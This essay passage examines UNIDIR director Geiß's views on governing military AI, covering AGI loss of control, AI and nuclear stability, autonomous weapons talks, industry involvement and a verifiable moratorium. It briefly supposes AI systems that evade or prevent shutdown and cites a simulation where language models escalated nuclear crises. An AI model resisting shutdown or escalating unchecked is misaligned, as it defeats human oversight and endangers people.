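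His other example was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many contexts with something like human flexibility. He saw two main risks: once such a system surpassed human intelligence, people "might lose the ability to govern or constrain its actions", and it might be hard to keep its goals in line with human values and well-being. He called the threat existential, but supported this only by saying that many experts find loss of control plausible.

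This problem differs from the loss of control in his work on weapons. The precautions he proposed there, such as a shutdown mechanism, would do little against a system that could prevent people from shutting it down.

Geiß expected significant advances towards AGI "over the next decade and beyond", a timeline that now looks slow. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, which might produce systems that people cannot understand or control.

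According to the record, Geiß asked the Council to hold regular "horizon-scanning" dialogues about new technology and to use UN experts through ad hoc briefings, such as an annual briefing on the Secretary-General's science and technology report. UNIDIR (2024) later described this slightly differently, reporting that he had proposed annual briefings on science.

The UN Security Council did not commit itself to annual briefings or regular dialogues. In its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), which members adopted unanimously the same day, the Council mentioned neither but promised to take scientific advances into account "more systematically, where appropriate". Members also had different worries, according to the United Nations' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024). Russia objected to one country entrenching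 its technological supremacy, and Guyana feared that developers would test the lethal effects of their tools in the developing world. In April 2025 UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina briefed Council members on AI, but at an informal meeting. The Secretary-General's science report that July went to the General Assembly.

### AI and nuclear stability

In his Tsinghua lecture, Geiß described the security environment as "dangerous". He was worried by the combination of pressures towards nuclear proliferation, "not enough discussion among the superpowers around nuclear weapons", and AI destabilising the whole system, Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* for the South China Morning Post. He had already warned at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025 that using AI at scale in weapons and military decisions could undermine strategic stability, according to UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general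 intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025). In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), he explained that he was less concerned about any single application than about the cumulative impact of many.

According to deterrence theory, the balance between nuclear powers is fairly stable while each believes it could retaliate after an attack. Rivals then gain little by striking first, and neither side has to launch on an uncertain warning. Proliferation creates more pairs of rivals who could misread each other, and without dialogue they have fewer chances to correct a mistake. AI can make this worse by speeding up events and by threatening the weapons each side relies on to retaliate.

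Much of the public debate concerns AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), raises concerns about reliability, transparency and human oversight in these systems. Geiß said in Beijing that countries broadly agree on keeping AI strictly out of nuclear command and control. That seems too optimistic. Persi Paoli and colleagues say only that several nuclear-armed states have declared no plans to integrate AI into nuclear decision-making, and the Arms Control Association reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems. Both can be true if humans still make the launch decision but base it on information from AI.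 SIPRI also finds that states have no shared definition of human control in this context.

Keeping AI out of nuclear command would not remove the danger, because AI in other military systems can also shorten decision time. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) covers early warning, surveillance, delivery systems and conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces. Suppose State A uses AI to track State B's mobile missile launchers in satellite images. State B fears losing the launchers and moves them out of their bases. State A's software flags the movement as preparation for an attack, and both governments have minutes to decide, although neither has put any AI into its nuclear command. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, warns of false alarms and of weaker confidence in the ability to retaliate. The quantum sensors that Geiß described to the Security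 Council could have a similar effect if they found submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on staying hidden.

Christopher Ford, a former US State Department nonproliferation official, is less worried about machines launching nuclear weapons. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, he notes that Russia apparently still has Perimeter, an automated system that seems meant for when the world is already ending. He thinks more systems that fire nuclear weapons autonomously are unlikely, though he would not rule out North Korea building one. He expects AI to advise leaders instead.

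If Ford is right, a ban on autonomous launch would prohibit something few governments want, and the harder question is whether AI advice makes leaders more dangerous. Such advice could make them safer. If a leader has ten minutes to respond to a warning and staff need six to compare radar and satellite data, software that does this in one minute leaves the leader nine minutes to think instead of four. The software might also expose a false alarm. But the benefit disappears if the military uses the saved time to act sooner, or if the leader cannot tell what the software's high confidence rating is based on.

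A leader with nine minutes to decide would also be badly served by software that never recommends backing down. The Irregular Warfare Center describes a simulation from early 2026 in which three language models faced nuclear crises. All three escalated under pressure, and none accommodated the opponent or withdrew while the pressure was acute. The models were making the decisions themselves, so the simulation does not show how a human leader would act on their advice.

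## Which international rules he thinks are possible

Geiß told an audience at Tsinghua in June 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current geopolitical climate, and called for pragmatic dialogue instead. Yang reports that Geiß thought countries already broadly agreed on three principles: humanitarian law applies to weapons that use AI, humans must keep control over the use of force, and AI should be kept out of nuclear command and control.

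This agreement is limited. Governments that accept humanitarian law for these weapons still disagree about what it requires of a commander. "Human control" has no agreed definition, so a government that wants an officer to approve every strike and one that thinks activating the weapon is enough can both endorse the principle. The nuclear principle, as he stated it, goes further than what nuclear-armed states have promised. Still, a state that has endorsed a principle cannot easily argue later that there should be no limit, which gives negotiators a starting point.

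A convention is also only one way to make rules. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) distinguish hard law, which has legal force, from soft law, which shapes behaviour without it. A treaty is hard law for the states that join it. General Assembly resolutions on military AI are not binding, but states can use them to request a report or start talks. Political norms are voluntary standards for how states should behave. Confidence-building measures demand even less, because states only exchange information or stay in contact to avoid misreading each other. Geiß wanted a treaty as a scholar, but as director he has worked mostly on the voluntary instruments.

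### A treaty on autonomous weapons alone

The convention that Geiß called unrealistic would cover all military AI, including software that recommends targets or plans supplies. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be much narrower, and states are closer to one. In 2023, Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. By October 2024, more than 120 states wanted to start negotiations, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2024).

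The ICRC also treats autonomous weapons differently from the wider military use of AI. In 2025 it urged the General Assembly's members to quickly negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. For the wider use, it asked them only to preserve human control and judgement in decisions that endanger people, and to follow up on a report by the Secretary-General. So one can think a general convention on military AI is unachievable and still press for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

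States will almost certainly miss Guterres's deadline, because on 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, the 128 parties to the CCW decided to spend the next two years developing an international instrument on these weapons. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate". Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. Germany and France had supported a similar division for years.

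The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. Most wanted it to be, but the United States, Russia and other countries that have the technology were reluctant. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The two-year timeline is therefore shorter than the United States had proposed, but Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch was also disappointed.

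Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Under consensus, a single opponent can block what 98 states support. In October 2023, at the First Committee meeting where Geiß presented UNIDIR's work, a Brazilian delegate, Soares Damico, described this effect in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus. According to the United Nations (2023) record, he said that delegations there face few political consequences for saying no, which encourages paralysis. He added that nothing stops states from negotiating a treaty directly in the General Assembly.

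Geiß's own 2015 advice to Germany allowed for this, since he recommended working mainly through the CCW but elsewhere if necessary. His remarks at Tsinghua don't contradict that advice, because they concerned the broader convention. But the reason he gave, the geopolitical climate, also affects the narrower treaty. If a treaty is realistic only when the United States, Russia and China will sign it, the prospects for a binding one on autonomous weapons are also poor.

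The disarmament researcher Elizabeth Minor rejected that condition in May 2025, arguing that rules would help even if some states stayed out. Companies could lose the treaty's parties as customers for prohibited weapons, and an army that fights alongside allies that joined might have to leave such weapons at home. Victims and journalists could also use the treaty as a clear standard for judging states that never joined. The 1997 landmine treaty had some of these effects. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, yet the legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ended.

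The same treaty also shows the limits of the argument. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A government that expects to be attacked will not easily give up a weapon its neighbour keeps, and autonomous weapons probably matter more to modern armies than mines do.

Minor's argument seems right for the protection of civilians, who would be safer wherever the treaty's parties fought. It is weaker for nuclear stability, which depends on the states that would stay out. Geiß's realism is therefore convincing for a general convention, since much of the danger he wants to reduce lies between the great powers, but it would be a poor reason to give up on a weapons treaty without them.

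It is harder to say when leaving the CCW becomes necessary. Pakistan criticised the CCW talks for covering only autonomous weapons, but still wanted talks on those weapons to continue in the CCW's expert group. The countries that build the weapons take part there, and they might not join a separate process. Waiting for the two years to end would keep them involved and show whether they will accept any serious limit. If they then block a text that most of the other countries support, there will be little reason to keep waiting.

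### Resolutions and summits

Pakistan complained that nobody at the CCW discusses how military AI affects stability between states. The General Assembly has since taken up the wider subject. In *UNGA 1C*, the Government of the Netherlands, one of the sponsors, explains that resolution 79/239 was meant to affirm that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and to ask the Secretary-General for a report on its opportunities and dangers, with the views of states and others. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the First Committee approved the draft in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against and 6 abstentions.

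The majority is impressive, but the request was modest and required no army to change anything. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's message to the Inaugural Global Conference on "AI, Security and Ethics"*, called the resolution "an important first step". A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges among states in Geneva in June 2026. The General Assembly took about a year and a half to produce a report and these exchanges. That is slow for a technology that changes every few months, but no other forum on military AI includes every UN member.

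UNIDIR helped at several points, for example by writing a briefing note for states, which had to submit their views by 11 April 2025 (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). Geiß addresses the First Committee as the head of an institute that serves all the committee's members. He used his 2023 statement mostly to report on UNIDIR's work, naming responsible military AI among the priorities for 2024, and said that the institute could perform "a critical bridge-building function". He had ten minutes to cover everything from space security to improvised weapons, which was too little time to set out a theory of regulation.

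Some campaigners question the committee's interest in technology. Acheson (2025), in *Tech Won't Save Us*, reports that during the debates on emerging technologies most states pleaded above all for an end to current wars fought with existing weapons. This is a fair point about priorities, though AI is already used in some of those wars.

Most of the political norms come from outside the UN. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted the REAIM summits, where governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners and adopt voluntary principles. The United States separately launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* describes these efforts as "incubators" for policy and links them to the UN resolution of 2024. The link seems plausible, since the Netherlands promoted both the first summit and the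 resolution.

UNIDIR has advised each REAIM host. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, Geiß told ministers and other delegates that REAIM was at an inflection point. According to UNIDIR (2026), he credited it with building global momentum, but said that future work needed coherence because UN processes were growing. This tactfully raised the question of whether governments still need a separate summit. REAIM can act without Russia's consent and lets companies take part, but a small foreign ministry may not have the staff to follow REAIM, the CCW and the General Assembly at once.

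His remarks in Spain were also more hopeful than his warnings elsewhere. He said that with proper governance, military AI could reduce harm to civilians by giving commanders better information, "highlighting uncertainty" and supporting more careful use of force. Showing officers how uncertain the software's output is would make it safer, provided they have time to read the warning.

UNIDIR's most useful contribution to REAIM is probably the regional consultations it ran in 2024 and 2025. Kenya hosted the African meetings in both years. The institute says the consultations made an international debate relevant to regions and individual countries. The summary report on the 2025 round, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, collects national policies and covers procurement, responses to incidents and crisis management. It includes data on which assurances buyers of different systems consider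 most important. Many countries will buy military AI rather than build it, so they may have more influence over its design through purchase contracts than through diplomatic speeches in Geneva.

### Security in global AI governance

Geiß also emphasizes coherence when he discusses AI governance in general. In a June 2026 interview with UNIDIR, he said that officials discuss AI separately under arms control, human rights, development and digital policy, and that these efforts do not connect well. He said the goal is better coordination, more capacity and better-informed dialogue, not "a single, unified framework".

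The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, and a new UN scientific panel presented its first report there. According to IISD (2026), the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI. But the General Assembly had limited both the dialogue and the panel to non-military AI. This probably made them easier to create, since governments guard their military secrets. The restriction makes less sense technically, because an army and a bank can buy the same language model with the same flaws.

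UNIDIR wants its Centre of Excellence to fill part of this gap. Persi Paoli said in the same interview that many of the best methods for testing AI and managing its risks come from outside the security world, and that the centre should bring them into it. According to its UNIDIR page, the centre will offer a forum open to governments, companies, academics and campaigners. The page also quotes Geiß saying that "no global security issue is more urgent than AI". The centre has no authority to make armies use the methods it shares.

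### Why companies are in the room

Companies have been central to UNIDIR's own dialogues from the start. The institute launched its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) with Microsoft in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. Afina and Persi Paoli report that most participants at the first meeting came from industry and research, with a few government representatives. The participants reviewed how armed forces and security services were using AI, and UNIDIR turned the discussion into advice for that year's REAIM summit in Seoul.

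RAISE also led to the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which UNIDIR first held in Geneva in spring 2025. UNIDIR (2026) calls that conference timely because it took place a few weeks before the deadline for views on the General Assembly's resolution. Geiß opened the second on 18 June 2026, directly after the states' informal exchanges, according to UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026). Diplomats could therefore hear from engineers in the same week as their own talks. UNIDIR says that its work on AI and security "transcends geopolitical barriers". The guest list may support that, but attending the same conference does not mean that rivals have agreed on anything.

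The case for including industry is strong because companies choose the training data, run many of the tests and maintain the software after an army has bought it. Diplomats who write rules without companies may demand something impossible or miss an easy safeguard. Gosia Loy, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, told the 2025 conference that it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the tech community from the outset (UN News, *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, 2025).

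But companies that sell to armies also profit from loose rules. Guterres told the 2025 conference that life-and-death situations must never be left to "chance, code, or corporate interest". Microsoft, which sells to armies, helps pay for the UNIDIR programme that runs RAISE, alongside eight governments, as Afina and Persi Paoli disclose. UNIDIR's *RAISE* page describes the roundtable as "neutral, trusted and independent". The government money makes the programme less dependent on one company, and disclosure helps, but that description still needs checking.

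The worry applies most concretely to the voluntary guidelines for companies that UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are developing, a project they presented in Coruña. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors. Some others preferred to stay anonymous. Contributors don't have to endorse the result or commit to anything, so a company could help weaken a guideline without the public knowing and then ignore the weakened version.

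UNIDIR could reduce this danger by publishing every contributor's name and proposals. Governments could do more, because the guidelines are also meant to show them what responsible procurement looks like, and a defence ministry that copies a guideline into a contract can enforce it in court. If enough buyers did this, the voluntary guidelines would have real consequences for companies, even without a treaty.

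### Contact between rivals

Confidence-building measures fit Geiß's view of what is possible because rivals can adopt them without first agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Suppose a software fault sends State A's drones towards State B's warship. If the two navies have a direct line and use it regularly, A can tell B that it has lost control of the drones, and B has some reason to believe it. States could also warn each other of large exercises with autonomous systems or explain how they conduct weapons reviews.

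UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) draws lessons for military AI from the UN's work on cybersecurity, including on cooperation and accountability. In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. Governments later set up a global directory of emergency contacts. The norms are an encouraging precedent for reaching agreement, but the record on compliance is discouraging, since governments have regularly accused each other of such attacks ever since. The directory requires less of governments, and compliance is easier to check by seeing whether a contact answers.

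According to UNIDIR's account, its technology team discussed such measures in A Coruña with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The centre and the Brookings Institution run an unofficial dialogue on AI between American and Chinese experts. Because the dialogue is unofficial, participants can explore ideas that their governments are not ready to defend, but they cannot commit anyone to them.

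### A moratorium, and how to check it

Geiß's boldest idea at Tsinghua was to prevent an unintended crisis through a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. "If I could make a wish", he said, the United States and China would take this up. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel at the same event, also wanted the two countries to lead on rules rather than wait for Europe.

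An agreement between two governments is easier to reach than a global convention, and scientists from both countries might agree on a danger that their diplomats could not discuss calmly. They would need a forum for this, but the mandate of the UN's scientific panel, an obvious choice, excludes military AI.

Verification is the bigger problem. Arms control has mostly dealt with things that inspectors can count or detect, such as nuclear tests, which seismographs register, and missile silos, which satellites can photograph. A drone looks the same whether or not its software waits for an operator's approval, and an update can change the software's behavior overnight. A threshold based on how independently a weapon acts would be almost impossible to check from outside.

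A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to monitor, because the largest models need big data centres that consume a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare a site's chips and power use with what the government had declared. But developers keep getting the same abilities from less computing power, so the two countries would have to lower the limit repeatedly. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the computing power whether a model was meant for military or civilian use.

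Scientists could instead define a dangerous ability, such as evading a shutdown. This definition would come closest to the loss of control that Geiß described to the Security Council, but applying it would require testing the models themselves. Neither the United States nor China will readily show its best models to the other, and either could submit a weaker version for testing. A jointly run laboratory that reported only whether a model had passed would protect some secrets, but it would still depend on both governments declaring every model, including those that private companies built.

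A moratorium might hold for a while even without verification if both sides fear the same thing, such as a system that their own officers cannot switch off, because neither government gains from having one. A moratorium would be least reliable if it covered an ability that wins battles and that the other side cannot see.
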